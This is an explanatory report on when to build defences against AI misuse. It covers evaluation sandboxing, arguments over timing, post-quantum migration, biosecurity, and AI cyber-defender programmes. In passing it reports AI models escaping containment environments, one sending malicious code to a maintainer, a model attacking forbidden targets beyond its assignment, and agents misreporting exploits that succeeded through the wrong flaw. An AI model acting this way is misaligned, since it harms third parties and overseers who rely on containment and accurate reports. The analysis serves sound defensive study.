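The institute's pause lasted about two months. If time horizons double every four months, they would have grown by about 40% in that time. The pause did not stop all testing, since ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute examined GPT-6 Astra before its September release. But the new rules may make its results harder to compare over time. If a model tested without internet access does worse than a predecessor that had it, the evaluators will have to work out whether the model or the change in conditions caused the drop.

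### Realistic tests or isolated ones

Real attackers have internet access and can download whatever tools they need. A model that fails in a sealed environment might succeed with the same access, so an evaluator who isolates it risks calling a dangerous model safe. The institute also points out that its incident revealed unexpected behaviour before more capable models were in wide use.

But the maintainer who received Mythos 5's malicious code had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Isolation can also improve a measurement, because a model without internet access can't look up the solution or leave material online for the next run. And evaluators don't necessarily need real victims to see this kind of behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues reproduced it in simulations, and the institute used simulations to find similar behaviour in Astra, although both knew what to look for from the July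 incident.

Isolation also matters much less when a model passes than when it fails and someone wants to use the failure as evidence of safety. Both Astra models completed "Zero Energy" without internet access, and connecting them would have added little to the warning. Evaluators could therefore start with a sealed test and add connections only after a failure, perhaps first to local copies of common tools and then to a few approved outside addresses under live monitoring. This would be slower than opening the whole internet, and evaluators with only days before a release might not have time for it.

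The isolation also has to work. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment meant to contain them, and Anthropic's had a connection they had been told didn't exist. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Nobody can fully verify this in advance for a new model, because the first evidence that an escape is possible may be a model escaping. The institute published a benchmark for sandbox escapes in March, but a result with no escapes applies only to the models tested. Evaluators therefore still need a person or program to watch each new model's first runs, with the ability to stop them.

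## When to begin building defences: now or decades later

Even a well-designed and safely run test gives only some months of warning, and many defences take years to build. Suppose time horizons double every four months and work on a defence starts only after a test result shows a need for it. By the formula used for safety buffers, a defence that takes three years to build needs a buffer of nine doublings, or 512-fold. If danger begins at 32-hour tasks, work would have to start when models can only do tasks of less than four minutes. A defence that takes ten years would need a buffer of about a billion-fold. No testing programme could use thresholds this low, so work on slow defences has to start before any test shows a need for it. People disagree about whether starting that early is prudent or wasteful.

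### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known argument for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist then at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might settle Mars in a few hundred years, and crowding and pollution might then kill some of them, but nobody can do anything productive about it now. Ng put the danger from AI hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and worried more about jobs. He was still making the comparison a year later, according to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

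Ng was talking about machines turning on people, not about criminals using them, but his reasoning applies to any danger that nobody has seen yet. He argued partly that the danger was far off, which is less convincing now. His other argument, that he didn't know how to work productively on something so remote, is harder to dismiss, because people who start before they understand a threat may defend against the wrong thing.

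OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is a common example of a premature alarm. In February 2019 the company announced the model but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Many people later thought the alarm excessive. The direct harm was small, a nine-month delay for one model, although the episode may also have made later warnings easier to dismiss. It is weaker evidence against building defences early, because OpenAI mostly withheld the model rather than building defences. The kind of problem OpenAI feared did arise a few years later, when other models made cheap machine-written text widespread.

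Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. Russell also revised the Mars comparison, because people are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He thought this was more like planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

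Russell's reply refutes the argument that preparation can wait because the danger is far off. But an asteroid is unusually easy to prepare for, because defenders can work out from its orbit what they have to stop and when. In 2015 nobody could have described the cyberattacks of 2026 that precisely.

### Which work gains from being early

A year before Ng's interview, the philosopher Toby Ord had suggested in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the best time to start depends on the kind of work. His main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on a distant threat may find that they chose the wrong threat or the wrong solution, that others would have solved it anyway, or that later tools would have made the job easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value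 of the same research done later.

Other work gains from an early start. Changing direction is more valuable the sooner it happens, because less effort goes the wrong way. Training people and making an organisation more efficient bring benefits for longer if done early. Recruitment and fundraising can compound, and Ord thought one early hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some projects have stages that must be done in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra workers at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this last reason, since the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

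This largely answers Ng's complaint, because people who don't yet know what to build can still train specialists, raise money and find out what they would need to know. Britain's AI institute did this kind of work from 2023, hiring evaluators and negotiating access to models. Specific work, such as building a cyber range like "Zero Energy", is better done late, because a range built in 2015 would have been obsolete long before a model could attempt it.

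Ord recommended about a decade of general preparation, followed by decades of more specific research, because experts surveyed at the time gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. The first decade ended in 2024. Twelve years after the essay, in *Broad Timelines*, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that was doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His 80% range was 3 to 100 years away. Help with hacking or pathogens requires much less capable AI, so by Ord's reasoning, specific work on those dangers should already have begun.

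### Replacing the world's encryption

Cryptographers have had to prepare for a threat decades ahead, and their experience shows how long a defence can take to build. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that protect most encrypted internet traffic. Nobody is publicly known to have built a large enough machine yet.

Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* explains why cryptographers can't wait for a quantum computer to arrive before preparing for it. A company can patch a faulty program or remove malicious software once someone discovers it. But encryption is built into the foundations of other systems and takes many years to replace, so there is no quick fix if it fails before a replacement is ready.

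Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep information confidential for a long time need to change even sooner than others. His rule for when to worry, known as Mosca's inequality, is

x + y > z,

where x is the number of years that information must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. The secrecy period counts because a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when the machine arrives, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later".

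Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years (x), switching to new encryption takes 15 years (y), and a machine that can break the old encryption is 20 years away (z). The new encryption will be ready five years before the machine, but anything sent between year 10 and year 15 will still use the old encryption and will still need to be secret in year 20. To protect that data, the defenders needed to start five years ago.

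According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began choosing replacement methods in 2016. That was 22 years after Shor's discovery, and NIST published the first standards in 2024. A White House memo of May 2022 had aimed to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035, but in June 2026 President Trump brought the most important deadlines forward. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* reports that federal agencies must protect the exchange of secret keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and digital signatures by the end of 2031. Putting key exchange first fits Mosca's reasoning, because intercepted messages stay valuable for years, while an attacker can't forge a signature until the quantum computer works,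 so x is close to zero for most signatures.

Agencies have until 2035 to finish the whole migration, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. In October 2026, NIST was still publishing advice on prioritizing the most sensitive systems, as Coker reported in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026). The US government will have needed 14 or 15 years from the start of the selection process to protect its most important systems, and 19 to protect the rest. Choosing the standards took eight of those years, and agencies could install little until that was done. Ord was right to include work that has to happen in sequence, and in this case that work needs a far longer head start than his couple of years.

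These dates may still be too late. A message that an agency sends under the old encryption in late 2030 will stay secret for ten years only if no quantum computer can break that encryption before late 2040. Microsoft expects to build a scalable quantum computer by 2029, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*. That is a company's forecast about its own product, and a scalable machine isn't necessarily large enough to break encryption. But Ann Dunkin, formerly the US Department of Energy's chief information officer, told FedScoop that the 2031 deadline was "way too late."

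This history also shows the risk of moving too early. In 2022 two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, one of the candidates to replace today's encryption, in 62 minutes on an ordinary computer. Anyone who had already moved to SIKE alone would have been less safe than before. NIST had been comparing several candidates, so it lost only one of them. Organisations can also prepare without committing to one method, by designing their software so that they can change the encryption in one place instead of in every program. Security specialists call this crypto-agility.

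Preparing for dangerous AI is harder than preparing for quantum computers in one important way. Shor's work identified which mathematical problems a quantum computer would solve, so cryptographers could look for others, but nobody has a comparable description of what AI models will do in ten years. Even with Shor's description, governments did not move quickly. "Harvest now, decrypt later" also has a rough equivalent in biology, because a laboratory method published today will still be available when a model can help a novice carry it out.

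### What two years of waiting costs

Mosca's inequality treats the arrival date as known. Suppose instead that a dangerous capability has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already. If defenders wait w years before starting and the defence takes L years, the chance that they finish late is

P = 1 − 0.9^(w + L).

For a defence that takes three years, this is 27% if work starts now and 41% if it starts in two years. The table also covers a defence that takes ten years. Its last column shows the average time people are exposed to the capability without the defence, counting cases where the defence is on time as zero.

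| Lead time | Work starts | Chance of being late | Average time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Now | 27% | 0.4 years |
| 3 years | In two years | 41% | 1.1 years |
| 10 years | Now | 65% | 3.8 years |
| 10 years | In two years | 72% | 5.2 years |

Waiting adds 14 percentage points to the chance of being late with the quick defence and 7 with the slow one. But it adds more time without protection for the slow defence, about 1.4 years compared with 0.7 for the quick one, because when a defence is likely to be late anyway, almost every year of delay becomes another year of exposure.

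These figures leave out what people learn by waiting. Suppose defenders who start now choose the right three-year defence with probability q, while those who wait two years will know which one is right. Starting now then succeeds with probability 0.73q, and waiting with probability 0.59. If the defenders can make only one attempt, they should start now only if q is above 81%. Few people could justify that much confidence about a new kind of threat, so in this case the calculation supports Ng's position.

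Most defenders can switch defences later, though. If they start now with q at 50%, and switch after two years if they have chosen wrongly, they have a 66% chance of finishing in time, compared with 59% if they wait. The extra seven percentage points justify starting now if the wasted work costs less than 7% of the harm that the defence would prevent. This supports starting early on defences that cost little relative to that harm, and stopping readily when they look wrong.

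Waiting two years probably wouldn't settle the matter either. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive probably won't clear up until it is almost here, when only the bluntest responses remain. He compares a government that assumes its preferred date to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord recommends preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least ready for it. But he doesn't want everyone to bet on early arrival, because long projects such as founding a research field can do a great deal of good if there is time for them.

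### The time before everyone has the capability

Defenders have some time even after the first dangerous model exists. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer runs from a capability's first appearance in frontier models until the capability is widely available. Toner argues that governments should use this period to build defences and should not expect to keep the capability out of circulation for good.

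Toner starts from the observation that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which took an estimated $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that cost. Toner compares this trend to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, and they would still fail.

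The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a real bottleneck. The essay accepts that people may misuse AI but argues that extraordinary government measures have extraordinary drawbacks.

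A developer's safety buffer ends when the developer has a dangerous model, and Toner's adaptation buffer begins at that point. Defenders can add the two together if the developer shares its test results with them. In the earlier example, a fourfold safety buffer gave eight months at the faster doubling time. The British institute's estimate of the open-weight lag in cybersecurity would add another four to seven, for a total of 12 to 15 months. A defence that takes three years to build would therefore still have to begin about two years before the first alarm.

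Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the adaptation buffer. Developers can delay the release of open-weight models with new capabilities, and researchers can get better at predicting which dangerous capabilities are coming. She doesn't claim this will be enough. If AI progresses very fast, several threats may arrive together, and a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also has less hope that adaptation would work against a model that escapes human control.

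Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to look for suitable defences. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing who has it, and they group measures by the stage of harm they address. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence limits the initial harm from that use, and remedy limits the wider damage that follows. If a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, for example, the company can hide their contact details (avoidance), train them to recognise such emails (defence), and plant misleading documents on its servers so that whatever the criminal steals is less useful (remedy).

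A society has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and checking that they work. Bernardi and colleagues call its capacity to do this resilience. This capacity also takes time to build, and knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee quick action. They note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely understood.

### Should policy wait for evidence?

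Many researchers and politicians object to acting before there is enough evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several versions of this view to answer it. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from human-level AI. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. A group of 17 academics argued that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence.

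This argument has considerable merit. A mistaken restriction can hold back useful research for years, and governments are usually slower to repeal a rule than to learn that it was wrong. Anthropic's biology filters show how much a precaution can hinder people it isn't meant for.

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence favours whatever is easiest to measure and whatever companies choose to disclose, and neglects harms that have no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, which made engineers more willing to ignore warnings. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation long after it was needed. This history shows that someone has to be responsible for finding the evidence, though it doesn't show that today's sceptics are wrong or insincere. The US government has made finding that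 evidence harder by deciding to stop its own testing centre from publishing.

The most useful part of their reply is the distinction between rules about what developers may do and rules about how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models is the first kind, and Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone it. Rules of the second kind might require a company to register a large model, assess its risks, report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers. Because these rules produce the missing evidence, the lack of it is a reason to adopt them sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures and argue that most of the burden is paperwork. They concede that the information might later lead to stricter rules, but only if people found it persuasive.

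This narrows the dispute considerably, because the 17 academics demanded strong evidence for highly committal policies, and registering a model commits a government to very little. California eventually took a similar approach when Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which contains disclosure rules.

Casper and colleagues' distinction doesn't cover spending on defences, though. Stockpiling masks doesn't restrict developers or produce evidence about AI. The case for it depends on what the masks cost, how long the stockpile takes to build, and what else the masks can be used for.

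### Slow defences against a pathogen

Toner's suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for disease, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. After OpenAI reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, she concluded that the adaptation buffer for that capability had already begun. The Active Site trial later suggested that that year's chatbots gave novices no large advantage in the laboratory, so the buffer may have started later. A warning that comes a year early does little harm when the defence takes three years or more to build.

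Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included rules on screening, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A defence that depends on an executive order can therefore be removed faster than it was built. Companies can still screen voluntarily, but an attacker needs to find only one that doesn't.

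The other defences are for use after an attacker has got through. Laboratories can test sewage or patient samples for genetic traces of pathogens, so health officials may notice an outbreak before hospitals fill up. Protective equipment lets nurses, drivers and power station workers keep working during an outbreak. Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles before people breathe them in. Cleaner air probably takes the longest to prepare because workers have to install equipment in each building. A government with money and willing suppliers can buy masks much faster, but once an outbreak has started, every other government will be trying to buy them too.

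Some of these defences depend much more than others on a correct forecast. The table includes a vaccine against a single pathogen for comparison.

| Defence | Benefit if no attack ever comes | What the forecast has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screening | Little, apart from catching careless orders | Attackers will need to buy DNA from a company that screens |
| Pathogen surveillance | Earlier warning of natural outbreaks | The pathogen will appear in the samples that laboratories collect |
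| Protective equipment | Useful in natural pandemics, but disposable masks deteriorate in storage | The equipment will block the pathogen's route of infection |
| Cleaner indoor air | Fewer ordinary respiratory infections | The pathogen will spread through the air |
| Vaccine against one pathogen | None, unless that disease appears naturally | Attackers will choose that pathogen |

If a defence's everyday benefits cover its cost, its owner can start now without taking a view on AI. A crowded school might recover the cost of better air through fewer sick days, while a warehouse with two employees probably wouldn't. Crypto-agility, the ability to switch encryption methods easily, is also useful regardless of AI, because every organisation will have to change its encryption at some point. The difficulty of predicting distant threats is a weak reason to delay defences like these. It is a much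 stronger reason to delay a vaccine against a particular pathogen, which can be worthless if attackers choose another. For vaccines, it makes more sense to prepare general technology and factories early and choose the target late.

Choosing only defences that nobody could regret can exclude valuable ones. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, lists choosing the plan with the least regret over the one with the most impact as a common mistake. A health ministry following the least-regret rule might pay for filters and surveillance and leave out DNA screening, which has little everyday use but is the only defence in the table that can stop an attacker before the pathogen exists.

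## Giving cyber defenders a head start

Some defences take much less time to prepare than new encryption or cleaner air. A programmer can sometimes repair a software flaw in an afternoon, so defenders could benefit from even a few months to prepare before a hacking ability becomes widely available. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave selected defenders a capable model, or a less restricted version of one, hoping the defenders would fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

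### Who gets access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *In the Wake of Anthropic’s Mythos, OpenAI Has a New Cybersecurity Model*, Anthropic released the model only privately because it thought hackers could exploit it, and announced an industry coalition that included its competitor Google. LWN, a Linux news site, says Glasswing provides funding and access to the latest models so that participants can find critical flaws before attackers do.

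A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defenders, and chose to admit more people than Anthropic had. It published an action plan the same month. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, OpenAI argued in the plan against restricting advanced models to a small group of approved organisations. It proposed instead to put tighter controls on each user and admit more users, including smaller providers of critical infrastructure. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, said that criminals don't need the most advanced models to do real harm. If she is right, withholding the best model from most defenders may hinder them more than it hinders attackers.

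OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models without the outer filters that block many cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them models that are trained specifically to find and exploit flaws and that refuse less often. OpenAI measured how often the models under each arrangement completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits together.

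| Model | Access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary customers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue users therefore get almost no more help with this kind of work than ordinary customers do. This test didn't cover the tasks OpenAI intends Blue for, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins.

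Applicants to either tier must prove their identity, make legal commitments about how they will use the models, and accept monitoring. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal.

The latest Red model is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security research. OpenAI introduced it on 5 November 2026 in *GPT‑6 Cyber* and rates it Critical, like Astra. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that a few Red customers got it first and the rest would follow within weeks. By default, requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface must come from approved networks. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were already using the model.

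After the summer's incidents, OpenAI also had to consider whether the model would attack something its user hadn't chosen. In a test that surrounded the assigned target with easier, forbidden ones, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond the assigned target in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never did so. A big search for flaws can involve thousands of runs, though, and even a rate of 0.07% would produce about seven violations in 10,000. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that OpenAI declined to explain what the model did in the test runs where it broke the rules, or whether it affected any real systems.

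### What GPT-6 Cyber found

OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them all as high severity. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, supports the general claim in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). He said the model found new high-severity flaws even after Mozilla had used several generations of frontier models to harden the browser, and that it helped Mozilla ship fixes to millions of users.

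Mozilla's security advisories allow a partial check of the total of 81. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* counted the credits for Firefox 159, released on 27 October, and found that OpenAI had reported 41 of the 167 flaws, all of them high severity. The advisory for Firefox 158, two weeks earlier, credited nine to an OpenAI researcher. That makes 50 in two releases, so 81 is plausible. The credits name the researcher and Codex Security, OpenAI's bug-hunting agent, so they don't confirm which model found the flaws.

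According to the advisory, Mozilla's own staff reported 102 of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159, including 12 of the 13 that would let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. OpenAI reported 41, none of which would allow such an escape.

The search of the Linux kernel was much larger. The kernel is the core of the operating system on Android phones and most cloud servers, and its code runs to more than 40 million lines. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided the work among groups of agents in mid-October. One group picked out the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. Another read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws. A third tried to trigger each possible flaw in an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724. Further agents tried to write exploits against machines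 with the usual protections switched on.

OpenAI obtained working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, each of which would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. The run cost $1.21 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. Two hacking competitions have historically paid $20,000 and $70,000 for one exploit of this type.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited only 166 in the same system. A defender who searched the kernel with the older model would therefore have missed at least 782 of the 948, and would need to search again with each new generation of models.

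These are OpenAI's own figures, and IBTimes Australia notes that independent verification is limited. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but OpenAI's staff found that 20 of them had worked through a different flaw from the one assigned. A maintainer relying on those results might have repaired the wrong code. OpenAI added an independent check for this error, and its researchers review every exploit and repair before sending it to the kernel's maintainers.

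OpenAI also says that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. When it finished its analysis after ten days, maintainers had already repaired 61, and people were publicly reporting or discussing another 299. Subtracting both groups from 948 leaves 588, so "previously unknown" probably means that nobody else had repaired or publicly raised them by then. If so, other people had independently found more than a third of what OpenAI found. Attackers with a similar model could presumably do the same, which is a good reason to repair the flaws quickly rather than rely on keeping them secret.

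### From a known flaw to a repaired machine

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone finds it, someone writes and checks a fix, and the owner of each affected machine installs it. AI has sped up some of these steps much more than others.

OpenAI's agents needed 12 hours to list the 2,308 candidate flaws in Linux and 30 hours to reproduce most of them, but repairs took longer. After ten days, maintainers had repaired 61 of the 948 flaws, about 6%, and another 43 had repairs waiting for inclusion. At that rate, maintainers would finish in mid-March 2027, but this is a rough estimate because they may have begun some of those repairs before OpenAI's search, and OpenAI was still preparing others. By 5 November, OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a report that the owners had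 patched everything, but OpenAI's own figures contradict that report.

A model can write the repair too, as GPT-6 Cyber did, but a maintainer still has to judge whether it is right. When LWN covered Glasswing, it warned that funding alone would not be enough because more reports mean more work for people who are already overburdened. The reports have at least improved. In The Register's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, said that AI-generated reports used to be obviously wrong or poor, and that real ones began arriving in about March. Smaller projects had suffered more from the bad reports. The team behind cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports because of them.

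In June, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started a scheme to reduce this burden. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that "discovery alone does not protect users", and promises that security engineers will review findings before maintainers see them. More than 30 open-source projects, including cURL, agreed to take part, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

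Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in his weekly update of 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports and that this "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. Elsewhere, the pressure was still growing. Google's threat researchers found that the number of flaws disclosed each month had more than doubled since January, and that the number attackers were exploiting had risen similarly.

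Installing a repair is the slowest step on many machines, and publishing the repair can make that delay more dangerous because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. An N-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that already has a public repair, and the patch gap is the time between publishing the repair and installing it. Few people used to have the expertise to write N-day exploits. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, working alone, built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox repairs. From 21 Windows kernel repairs, and without source code, it built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control.

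Open-weight models can already do some of this. In *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Thomas describes an experiment in which researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gave GLM 5.3 the information available when particular Firefox versions came out. The model built attacks that combined several flaws and compromised six versions, so defenders no longer have a head start against attacks of this sort.

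Suppose half of the machines still lacking a security patch install it each week. The share still exposed after t days is 2^(−t/7). If an attacker needs 30 days to turn the patch into an exploit, about 5% of machines are still exposed when the exploit is ready. If the attacker needs one day, about 91% are still exposed, even though owners install the patch just as quickly.

Mozilla is trying to reveal less to attackers when it fixes flaws in Firefox. It already holds back some of the tests that show how to trigger a flaw until users have received the fix. It also plans to publish some fixes at different times for the sandbox and the part of Firefox that displays pages. An attacker usually has to get through both, and separating the fixes would give someone who works out one flaw fewer clues to the other.

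### How long the head start lasts

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. The British institute found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, an open-weight model will match Astra, and this period will end, roughly between early January and early April 2027.

The two ends of that range come from different kinds of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Anthropic's February model, Opus 4.6, on short tasks, but only like Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer attacks in cyber ranges. An open-weight model might therefore match Astra at finding individual flaws in January, but at breaking into whole networks only in April. CAISI, the American centre, tested GLM-5.2 separately and also placed its cyber abilities level with Opus 4.6, but its overall abilities level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On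 CAISI's comparisons, the model was about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than it was overall.

GPT-6 Cyber arrived two months into the period, so defenders who got it on the first day had two to five months left before an open-weight model was likely to match Astra. GPT-6 Cyber is better than Astra at most cyber tasks, and if the lag is the same, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. At October's pace, Linux maintainers would finish their repairs around March 2027, and the repairs would still need to be installed.

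The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was less precise, expecting a match at some point in 2027. This caution is sensible because the estimated lag is based on a handful of models, and the lag could lengthen if Astra depended on something that other developers find hard to copy.

Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the period a little. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability, while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Toner recommends this kind of delay, but two weeks adds only about an eighth to a four-month lag.

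It is also unclear how much safer the repairs will make people by then. Defenders who fix 95% of the 948 Linux flaws still leave 47, and an attacker with an ordinary account needs only one. Repairs help much more where an attacker has to get through several layers. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of having a working exploit for each of two layers, and repairs cut each chance to 30%. If the chances are independent, the chance of getting through both layers falls from 81% to 9%.

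But a hardened layer can still be cheap to break. OpenAI also tried its system on a version of the Linux kernel that Google had hardened, which exposes fewer parts to attack. The system produced 21 exploits for $32,936. They cost about $1,570 each, roughly a fifth more than on an ordinary system. OpenAI recommends adding sandboxes and other isolation around the kernel, but these can fail too. In its own tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models escaped from isolated virtual machines and ran code on the host computers. OpenAI used those results to repair the software and tighten its network restrictions.

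### What the NCSC advised in December

Most organisations will never search a kernel for flaws, and the NCSC's advice of December 2026 is aimed at them. In it, Peter Haigh told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. According to Help Net Security's summary, they should disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, keep a list of what remains connected and who owns it, and fix flaws "within hours, not days". They should also watch continuously for intruders, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups, and practise isolating and recovering their systems.

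According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new but said it had become more urgent. The familiarity is an advantage, because these measures also work against human attackers and are useful no matter when an open-weight model catches up. The demand for repairs within hours is much harder to meet. A bank may have staff on duty all night, but a school with one technician doesn't, and installing an untested repair can break software the school relies on. For such an organisation, having fewer systems on the internet is probably more realistic than repairing all of them within hours.

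### Objections to choosing defenders

Restricted access can leave smaller defenders behind. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models. In November, some security researchers complained that limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's own completion rate of 2.0% for Blue users supports their complaint, at least for work that requires building an exploit.

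OpenAI's main response is a promise of $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak for government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources. This would pay for about 820 searches of the same size and cost as the Linux one. It would not pay for staff to act on the results, and a small water company is more likely to lack those staff than money for searches. OpenAI also lets security companies build its models into their products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) presents this as a way to reach more organisations. A small company could then benefit without applying to Daybreak or employing anyone who can use a specialised model.

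Small organisations also benefit when the makers of common software have access. A clinic that runs Linux and Firefox gets the resulting fixes even if OpenAI hasn't given the clinic itself access. But the software makers won't check the clinic's own website, passwords or network setup.

Old systems are a harder problem, because some have no maintainer left to write a repair, and others run equipment that the owner can't easily stop. The NCSC advises owners to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system they can't scan, repair or monitor, and to assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. This is good advice for a forgotten web server, but it is less useful to a power company whose control software has to keep running for years.

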